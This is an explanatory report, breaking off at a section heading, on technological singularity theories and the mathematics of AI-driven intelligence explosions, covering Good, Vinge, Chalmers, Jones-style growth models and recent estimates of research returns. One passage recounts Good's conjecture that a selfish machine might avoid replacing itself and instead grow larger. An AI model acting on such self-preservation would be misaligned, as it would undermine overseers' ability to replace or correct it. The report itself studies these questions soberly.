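# Varieties of technological singularity: intelligence explosions and market-driven transitions

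## What is a technological singularity, and how do accounts of it differ?

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that people can no longer use past experience to predict what comes next. Mathematicians, novelists, economists and the heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have used the term in different ways. Most of them expect an acceleration beyond anything in the historical record, but they disagree about its cause and where it leads. One group of accounts attributes it to AI that designs better AI, which then designs better AI in turn. The other attributes it to capital and markets, with firms buying machines that can do people's work and using the money the machines earn to buy more. Suggested outcomes range from human extinction to lasting abundance.

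### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's tribute to his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In one sentence of the tribute, published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in 1958, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. He gave no argument for this and did not mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so erratically that it approaches no value, not even infinity, but Ulam did not say whether von Neumann meant the term in this sense. In the mid-1950s, von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* had described an "accelerating industrial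 revolution" that was running out of new territory to expand into, which had been its safety margin.

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines to the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to Good's idea. In the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole (the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the passage in its *Singularity* entry). He set out the case at length ten years later.

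Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected minds above the human level within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought they could arise from computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. He compared their arrival to the gap between animals and humans. Animals solve problems at roughly the speed of natural selection, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many of the same problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments at far higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and humanity, and would go on to make still more capable minds in even less time. Because people's models of the future all come from a world in which humans were the cleverest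 agents, Vinge argued that at the singularity "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw an early sign of this among his fellow novelists, who used to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead and now ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

The future beyond the singularity is less opaque than the black hole comparison suggests, and Vinge himself later softened the claim. His conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), explain that he borrowed the word from mathematics, where it marks the loss of some regularity and not necessarily an infinity, and from physics, where it marks a place where the rules change. He described what lies beyond as "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before, which is much easier to defend than the claim that it can't be known at all.

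### Three schools, and what they leave out

The term "singularity" came to have so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expected Good's intelligence explosion, tried to separate them in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. He described three schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

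The core claim of the *accelerating change* school, that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, that let forecasters date future inventions fairly precisely. The core claim of Vinge's *event horizon* school is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and produce a future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being equally smart. The core claim of the *intelligence explosion* school, that of Good and Yudkowsky, is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average,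 more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process produces superintelligence, meaning minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099 means forecasting past the arrival of superhuman minds, which is impossible under the strong event-horizon claim. It also means assuming that those minds will progress no faster than human engineers did, which contradicts the intelligence-explosion claim. The strong event-horizon claim is also weak because people can know quite a lot about what a superior mind will achieve without knowing how. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To know where it would move,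 one would have to play at its level, but a beginner could have predicted with some confidence that it would win.

The larger difficulty for this report is that the three-school scheme sorts accounts by how they expect change to unfold and how much of it they think anyone can foresee. The only causes it includes are technology or intelligence acting on itself, which leaves out investment, competition and prices. An economist might expect runaway growth once machines can replace workers without believing in smooth curves, unforeseeable minds or systems that redesign themselves. Her view could be classed as accelerating change, but that would omit her central claim that profits and reinvestment drive the feedback loop.

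*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term, including a phase transition to new forms of organisation, a crisis of growing complexity, and the point at which growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. None has markets as its defining cause. Sandberg comes closest when he separately remarks that a singularity might be local, the takeoff of one entity or a small group, or global, a change in the whole economy.

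### Driver and endpoint

Accounts of the singularity can be classified better than the three schools allow by their driver, the process that causes the acceleration, and their endpoint, the state of the world it leads to. This classification also covers two writers who fit none of the schools. The philosopher Nick Land regards capitalism itself as the intelligence that is taking off, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects free enterprise to use technology to create abundance.

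| Account | Driver | What accumulates | Who or what decides | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | AI that designs better AI | Machine intelligence | Researchers at first, AI systems later | Superintelligence |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds above the human level, by any route | Intelligence | Rival states and firms, then the new minds | A post-human era |
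| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Each technology helping to make the next | Know-how and computing power | Nobody in particular | Intelligence far beyond today's human level |
| Runaway investment (growth economists) | Reinvestment in machines that replace labour | Capital | Owners and firms, by expected return | Ever faster growth with little human work |
| Capitalism as an intelligence (Land) | Competition and technology driving each other | Techno-capital, the two regarded as one system | The process itself | Humans no longer in charge |
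| Market abundance (Andreessen) | Free enterprise | Knowledge, tools and wealth | Entrepreneurs and customers, through prices | Material plenty for people |

The accounts in the table overlap more than its separate rows suggest. Competition drives much of the process even in Vinge's account, where intelligence is supposed to be the driver. He held that no government could stop the process, because the competitive advantage of each advance in automation, "economic, military, even artistic", is so great that banning one only lets someone else achieve it.

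The force driving a singularity also does not determine its outcome. In *Technological Singularity*, a magazine version of the same essay, Vinge (1993) considered outcomes ranging from human extinction to a golden age in which humans become their own successors and live as long as the universe lasts. A rich, highly automated society without superhuman minds might satisfy many free-market optimists, but Vinge thought it would amount to "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed" and would mean that the singularity had not happened.

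### The arithmetic of runaway growth

Both families make claims about speed, and one equation is enough to compare them:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the level of whatever accumulates (technology, machine intelligence, capital), dA/dt is its rate of growth, k is a positive constant, and the exponent p measures how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(p−1). The pattern of growth depends on whether this rate falls, stays constant or rises as A increases.

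If p is below 1, the proportional growth rate falls as A grows. A still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last; at p = ½, for instance, A grows roughly with the square of time. If p equals 1, the rate is constant, so A grows exponentially and every doubling takes equally long. If p is above 1, the rate rises with A, each doubling is quicker than the last, and A reaches infinity at a definite date. Starting from a level A₀, this takes 1/[(p−1)kA₀^(p−1)] years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

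Infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time. When p = 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 4 years. This total depends heavily on p and can be long. If the first doubling again takes 2 years, growth reaches infinity after about thirty years at p = 1.1 and after nearly three centuries at p = 1.01.

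Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, built a model of this kind four decades ago. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the observation that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that the pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once artificial computer scientists equalled the human ones in number, the workforce would have doubled, and the cost would halve in two years instead of four. Let c be the size of the combined community, with c = 1 at the start, and let R be the yearly spending on machines to enlarge it. His two assumptions, that spending buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper and that researchers make computing cheaper, combine into

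dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

where the constant a reproduces the old four-year halving. When c is large the squared term swamps the rest, and this is the p = 2 case. At R = 1, a rate of spending that would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices, c reaches infinity after 4.6 years. A tenth of that spending gives 11.1 years, and a hundredth gives 21.5. So a hundredfold cut in the budget delays the infinity less than fivefold. With no budget at all, however, c stays at 1 for ever. An early and influential piece of reasoning about self-improving AI already had money in it as an input.

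Solomonoff expected growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years, not an infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually indicates "a breakdown of the validity of the equations". In the halving series, the tenth doubling would take about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes, which is too short to train a frontier AI system or build a chip factory. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes the general point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time for one trip round the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. He doubts that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will reach infinity this way. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), Chan and colleagues, whose definition appears below, treat the infinity the same way in their supplementary material.

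Such models can still be useful even if they eventually fail. By the tenth doubling A has already grown a thousandfold, and a model that held until then would have been right about most of what mattered. Sandberg complained about critics who hear "singularity", think of a mathematical infinity, and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He also noticed economists choosing equations specifically to rule out explosive growth, which seems to assume that a model must hold for all time to be useful.

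Superexponential growth need not follow a power law. If dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate rises without limit, but A stays finite at every date. Ord takes this as a warning against assuming that every accelerating process reaches infinity in finite time.

### Competing definitions

The meaning of "intelligence explosion" varies along the same lines as that of "singularity". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve the phrase for the case in which AI capabilities go "to infinity in finite time". They call a milder case "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up although outside inputs, such as human labour and computing hardware, do not grow. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calls nearly the same case a "software-driven intelligence explosion". In *What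 if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use the phrase to mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less.

Whether an event counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. If AI research ran at ten times its usual pace for two years and then fell back, that would be an explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition but not under Cunningham and colleagues', because nothing went to infinity. If the rate of progress with fixed hardware and staff rose from 5 per cent a year to 6 per cent over several decades, and kept rising slowly, that would satisfy Tadepalli's definition but fall far short of Chan and colleagues'. The infinity definition is the tidiest of the three, but if no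 real quantity becomes infinite, it describes how a model behaves, and no one could ever observe the event. From here on, this report therefore uses "intelligence explosion" as Chan and colleagues do, to mean years of progress in months or less.

That still leaves open what sort of progress counts. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed, doubting that even a thousand years of a dog's experience would add up to any human insight. In several recent models, A stands for computing efficiency, which determines how many artificial researchers a given stock of hardware can support. Ord remarks that it is labour that explodes in these models.

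The announcements of 2026 were narrower than they sounded. That summer, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk had been saying much the same since January, on the ground that AI was already superhuman at many things. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills". Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development, and in that sense the remarks had some basis, because AI systems had begun to take over parts of AI research. But the process still depended on people, who, as Axios notes, chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. The executives were therefore saying that this acceleration had started, and they led companies whose investors were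 betting on exactly that. None of the quoted remarks amounts to Vinge's claim that prediction has failed, or reports years of progress arriving in months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred to speak of "the AI exponential", and an exponential, taken literally, is the case p = 1, which never reaches a singularity.

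## How would AI that improves AI set off an intelligence explosion?

The case for an intelligence explosion began as a few sentences by I. J. Good, and much of the later work fills gaps he left. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, which includes designing machines. He concluded directly from this that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an explosion would "clearly" occur once a machine was good enough to design a better one.

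### What Good left unsaid

Good's definition guarantees that the first ultraintelligent machine designs better than people do, but it doesn't state that the machine can improve on itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing step. If people designed the first such machine, it is among the machines people can design. Because it is a better designer than any human, it can produce something better than the best human design, and therefore better than itself. If the same reasoning holds for each successor, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

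However, an endless series of improvements need not be an explosion. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the first, the third is 5 per cent more intelligent than the second, and so on, with the percentage gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, yet none is more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. Good needed three further assumptions to get an explosion.

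His argument depends on skill at designing AI continuing to rise with intelligence. He defined the first machine as better than people at everything, which includes designing AI, but the definition doesn't cover later machines, which might improve greatly in other abilities but little in this one. The argument also depends on each gain making the next at least as easy. Otherwise, the improvements could shrink, as they do in the example. Finally, it depends on no other input running short. A machine can think up a better design by itself, but building and testing the design may take chips, electricity, data and experiments, and a more intelligent designer doesn't automatically have more of these.

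Good (1962) also remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. His solution was to let it improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger". A larger machine needs more hardware, so this solution relies on the assumption that inputs don't run short.

### What Yudkowsky and Chalmers added

In a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the workers experience time. Once AI systems of human ability do the work, faster computers also make the workers faster, so each doubling takes less calendar time than the last, as in Solomonoff's model. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and stopped relying on hardware trends. His 2007 comparison with a nuclear chain reaction lasted better because it sets a threshold: each improvement must lead to more than one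 similar improvement. The shrinking series of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent falls short of that threshold. Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky. It refers to AI helping to make more capable AI, whether people still do most of the work or none of it.

Chalmers pointed out that an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence could each happen without the other, but that they reinforce each other. He imagined a machine that needs two years of its own working time to build a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. If every successor can do the same, infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years, and intelligence grows beyond any finite level. He added that the laws of physics would stop this short of infinity.

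Chalmers also laid the argument out as numbered premises, so that critics could see what they had to deny. The premises are that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist within centuries, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and that superintelligence will follow within decades after that. By superintelligence he meant something as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Each premise allows for "defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to prevent the next step. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would have made the conclusion trivial. A critic who thinks AI research becomes too hard therefore has to reject the last premise rather than cite a defeater. Economists already had an equation for how hard research becomes.

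### From Jones's equation to an AI feedback loop

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research drives technological progress in a whole economy. Ord explains how recent writers have adapted it to AI. Its central equation is:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. Dividing both sides by A makes the equation easier to read, because the left side becomes the proportional growth rate of technology:

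growth rate = δL^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Jones assumed that it is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.4, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 24 per cent unless more researchers join.

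With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls towards zero as A rises. Jones argued that modern economies had grown steadily because technology allowed the population to grow exponentially, which kept the supply of researchers growing.

AI could provide researchers much faster than population growth does. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A now stand for the efficiency of their software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many artificial researchers. With C as the amount of hardware, the research workforce is L = CA. Putting CA in place of L gives:

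dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant k, and this becomes the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1+λ−β. Better software now increases the workforce, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which subtracts β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β.

The literature uses the letter r inconsistently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, here called p, while most other writers use it for the ratio λ/β, the returns to research effort. Here r always means λ/β. The values of p and r usually differ, but they cross 1 together, because p − 1 = λ − β = β(r − 1).

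The threshold holds even if progress doesn't follow this curve exactly. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, show that a modelled capability A reaches infinity in finite time if its growth rate always stays at or above some curve kA^p with p greater than 1. The threshold also holds when improvements arrive at random intervals. In the model in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, an explosion is still certain when r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. Randomness makes the date uncertain, and this uncertainty stays large relative to the time remaining, even for a forecaster who knows every parameter and is already close to the explosion.

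### Two worked examples

A modest difference in β can determine whether there is an explosion or a slowdown. In both examples below, λ is 0.6 and software efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year.

| | Ideas get harder slowly | Ideas get harder quickly |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| p = 1+λ−β | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| r = λ/β | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Time for first doubling | 7.1 months | 8.0 months |
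| Time for first ten doublings | 3.4 years | 11.1 years |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | 4 times the initial rate | 35 per cent of the initial rate |
| Long run | Infinite after about 4.5 years | Unlimited growth, but each doubling takes longer |

When β is 0.4, every doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent, so each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. After ten doublings, the software is about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, and the eleventh doubling takes less than two months. When β is 0.75, every doubling lowers the growth rate by about 10 per cent, and the eleventh takes almost two years.

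The first doublings differ by less than a month, so someone with imperfect measurements might mistake the two processes for each other, even though the first process is heading toward infinity and the second is already slowing down.

### How long each round takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, with even the slightest improvement immediately helping produce the next, but AI development proceeds in rounds. Developers, human or artificial, have to design, train and test a system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

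His theorem gives two conditions for a finite-time singularity, and both must hold. A must grow without limit as the rounds continue, and the total length of all the rounds must be finite, even if there are infinitely many. Each round adds only a finite amount to A, so A cannot reach infinity without infinitely many rounds. These fit into a finite period only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough, for example by halving in length each time. Rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so they rule out a finite-time singularity however large the gain in each round.

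If the length of a round has any fixed minimum, growth can therefore be superexponential but cannot reach infinity in finite time. Suppose every round takes six months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after two and a half years, but it is finite at every date. The continuous equation with the same numbers, dA/dt = A² with time counted in rounds, reaches infinity by the end of the first round. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* has a similar result for its own model, where any fixed delay before improvements feed back into research prevents the infinity.

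Each round of improvement seems likely to need some minimum amount of time. Ord points out that some improvements to AI take seconds, such as rewriting the scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and directs its work. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. An AI system could rewrite its scaffold many times a day, but it would probably soon run out of gains if nothing else changed.

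Ord finds it quite plausible that progress would be roughly exponential while humans do the research, then become superexponential as AI takes over their work and each round of improvement gets shorter. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, and it would eventually level off as the systems approach some limit.

This removes the infinity from the models, but the danger remains. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress happening in months, and a constant speed-up is enough for that. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed the same, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

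### Cheaper labour or greater intelligence?

Because A stands for efficiency, these equations describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and each artificial researcher may be no cleverer than before. Efficiency is a useful measure partly because it can be counted, whereas intelligence has no agreed scale. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence, and the best strategy would presumably improve both efficiency and intelligence.

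The bound holds only if the AI systems can already do all the research, as the step L = CA assumes. Some tasks may be beyond them, in which case extra copies would help little. Tadepalli uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

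His October 2026 paper therefore divides research into tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Efficiency includes some improvements that people would ordinarily call gains in capability. If a system that already writes code starts writing better code with the same amount of computing, Tadepalli counts that as efficiency, because the system could already do the task.

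Neither kind of progress is enough by itself. Efficiency gains alone eventually run into a shortage of people to do the tasks that AI can't. Suppose that AI can do half of all research tasks and becomes so efficient that its labour is practically unlimited. People can then concentrate on the other half, but their work still limits total output. Under Tadepalli's baseline assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, total research output is at most about six times what people could produce alone. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times the human level.

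Hardware limits what gains in capability alone can achieve. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the available hardware can run only the same number of artificial researchers, who then have to cover more tasks.

The two conditions can be written in the same terms as before. Let η (eta) be the percentage rise in efficiency for each 1 per cent rise in A, and let μ (mu) be the percentage fall in the share of tasks left to people. Let σ (sigma) measure how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another, from 0 for not at all to just under 1. A self-sustaining acceleration then requires both

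λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

If η is 1, the first inequality is the familiar condition that r exceeds 1. The second inequality, which is new, requires the human share of research to shrink quickly enough, and it is easier to meet when tasks can substitute for one another. AI never has to take over the last human task, as long as the remaining share keeps shrinking.

Tadepalli's estimates put efficiency close to its threshold and capability well above its own. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he declines to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the simulations, which is a problem for anyone who judges the risk of an explosion only by what new models can do. The model has large gaps. It includes the hardware that runs artificial researchers but not the hardware they need for experiments, and it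 cannot represent fully automated research. If AI became better than any human at judging which ideas to pursue, this would count in the model only as a gain in efficiency.

### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is the most systematic philosophical attack on this whole line of argument. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to end up orders of magnitude above ours. The claim he doubts is much stronger than the claim that AI could compress years of progress into months, and some of his objections apply more strongly to it.

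Thorstad argues that research usually becomes less productive as the easy discoveries run out. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, held from 1971 to 2014 only because spending on chip research rose enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in its productivity. Artificial researchers would face the same decline, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

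Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but the Jones equation already includes this effect as β, and an explosion can still occur. In the first worked example, after ten doublings, maintaining the original growth rate takes about 100 times as much research labour. The same ten doublings make the AI workforce about 1,000 times larger, so progress accelerates. In the second example, the labour required rises nearly 6,000 times, and the workforce cannot keep up. Showing that ideas get harder to find therefore doesn't settle whether an explosion would occur. Thorstad's case would be stronger if β itself increased as researchers approached the limits of what is possible, and convenience is the only justification for keeping β constant in the equation.

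The objection does succeed against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes a model in which intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months. Bostrom assumed that further progress becomes easier in proportion to the intelligence already achieved. He also assumed that a machine's design effort is proportional to its intelligence. Together, these assumptions amount to setting λ to 1 and β to 0 in Jones's equation, so ideas never get harder to find. Bostrom supported the first assumption with a doubling of capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thought was broadly in line with Moore's law. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was nowhere near constant.

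His next concern is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm can be made faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times as fast. He expects similar bottlenecks in the mining, factory building and electricity generation that better hardware requires. Tadepalli's model has the same tenfold limit if AI can do nine-tenths of research tasks and no task can substitute for another. The limit keeps rising if the share of tasks AI can't do keeps shrinking. That answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't show that AI will learn the remaining tasks fast enough. Tadepalli also leaves out experiments, which are one of the most likely bottlenecks.

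Physical limits are harder to dispute. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms wide, packing them more densely risks overheating, and new chip factories cost billions. Chalmers accepts that such limits exist but thinks the human brain is probably nowhere near them, which would leave plenty of room for greater intelligence. The software loop also does not depend on better hardware, but it does assume that software can still improve a great deal. Thorstad suspects that some algorithms may already be close to their best possible performance. Ord allows that an explosion could stop well short of perfect intelligence, for example at the limits of neural networks or of the available training data. Physical and practical limits may therefore affect how far an explosion goes more than whether it starts.

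Thorstad's most original objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a survey that found exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but he doubts anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

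Part of Thorstad's evidence of slow growth depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go programs are rated in Elo points, and Ord explains that the Elo scale is the logarithm of a player's strength as measured by the odds of winning. Steady progress in Elo points is therefore exponential progress in those odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one, which equally undermines Thorstad's evidence and any claim that machines will become a thousand times more intelligent than people. The labour models avoid this problem because they depend only on how much research gets done. A version of his worry still applies to them, because research output may rise much more slowly than the number of artificial researchers, and λ measures this effect.

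All these objections reflect Thorstad's view that a claim this ambitious should start with a low probability and needs strong evidence to overcome it. Chalmers supported the claim with his proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least as large a percentage gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His historical example was Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over ordinary people as a designer apparently let him design a computer when they could design nothing much. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, and is weak evidence about later stages. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, which casts doubt on the first of Good's hidden assumptions.

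Ord's mathematics supports the complaint that one early success proves little, but it also counts against confident scepticism. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future course of the returns, so measurements over a limited period can neither establish nor rule out a singularity unless the forecaster assumes how returns will change afterwards. Ord still treats returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion and returns below it as some evidence against. He would also want to know whether returns are rising or falling, and how much shorter each round of improvement can get.

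## Is AI research now speeding itself up enough?

If AI did all AI research, progress would speed up as long as r, the returns to research effort, stayed above 1 and nothing else ran short. Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could prevent this: ideas get harder to find, computing power and data are limited, some tasks resist automation, and some steps take time however many researchers there are. Economists have rough estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, but much less evidence about the other three.

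### Ideas that get harder to find

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared research effort with its results in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field each year, and results by earlier estimates of software efficiency. If this year's models need a third of the computing power that last year's needed to perform equally well, software efficiency has tripled. They then fitted Jones's equation with Bayesian statistics, starting from a deliberately wide range of possible values for r and using the data to narrow it.

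The central estimate was above 1 in all three fields, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models it was 1.89, meaning each doubling of research effort made software about 3.7 times as efficient. But the uncertainty ranges are wide, and only the one for language models lies entirely above 1. In reinforcement learning the range runs from 0.38 to 2.71, so a doubling of effort could have made software anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.5 times as efficient.

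Other researchers have obtained similar or lower values. Tadepalli lists his own estimate alongside one for computer vision by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden and one for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
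| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Tadepalli's estimate, from late October 2026, is the most recent. The other AI estimates mostly measure the fall in computing power needed to train a model, but the number of artificial researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to use one. He therefore started with the computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, which had been falling a little more than threefold a year. Because this figure came from a few openly available models over a short period, he combined it with three estimates based on training. Together, they showed efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. When both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their logarithmic growth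 rates, here 0.92 to 0.86, or 1.07.

The estimate of r is too close to 1 to say whether r is above or below the threshold. In Tadepalli's simulations, no runs produce an explosion when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its plausible range, but 85 per cent do when it is in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for knowing all the other inputs exactly.

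Ho and Whitfill acknowledge faults in their data. Language-model researchers borrow ideas from other fields, so counting only papers about language misses some of the effort behind their progress. If the missing effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, the true r is higher than Ho and Whitfill's estimate. However, computing power was also growing very fast while software improved. Chan and colleagues point out that some gains credited to better software may have depended on that growth, in which case r would be lower once the supply of hardware stopped growing.

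### Tenfold in eighteen months

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. The averages across the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then raises its growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. After about eight and a half doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

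The timing is less certain than the acceleration. The average λ used here, 1.40, is above Jones's maximum of 1 and implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill regard such values as unrealistic and hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either number alone. If λ is lowered to 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months instead of 17. With λ at 0.6, the value in the earlier worked examples, it takes about three years.

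The calculation also requires software to become more than 300 times as efficient before the returns fall below 1. Chan and colleagues say it is uncertain how much improvement is possible before then.

### Computing power and data

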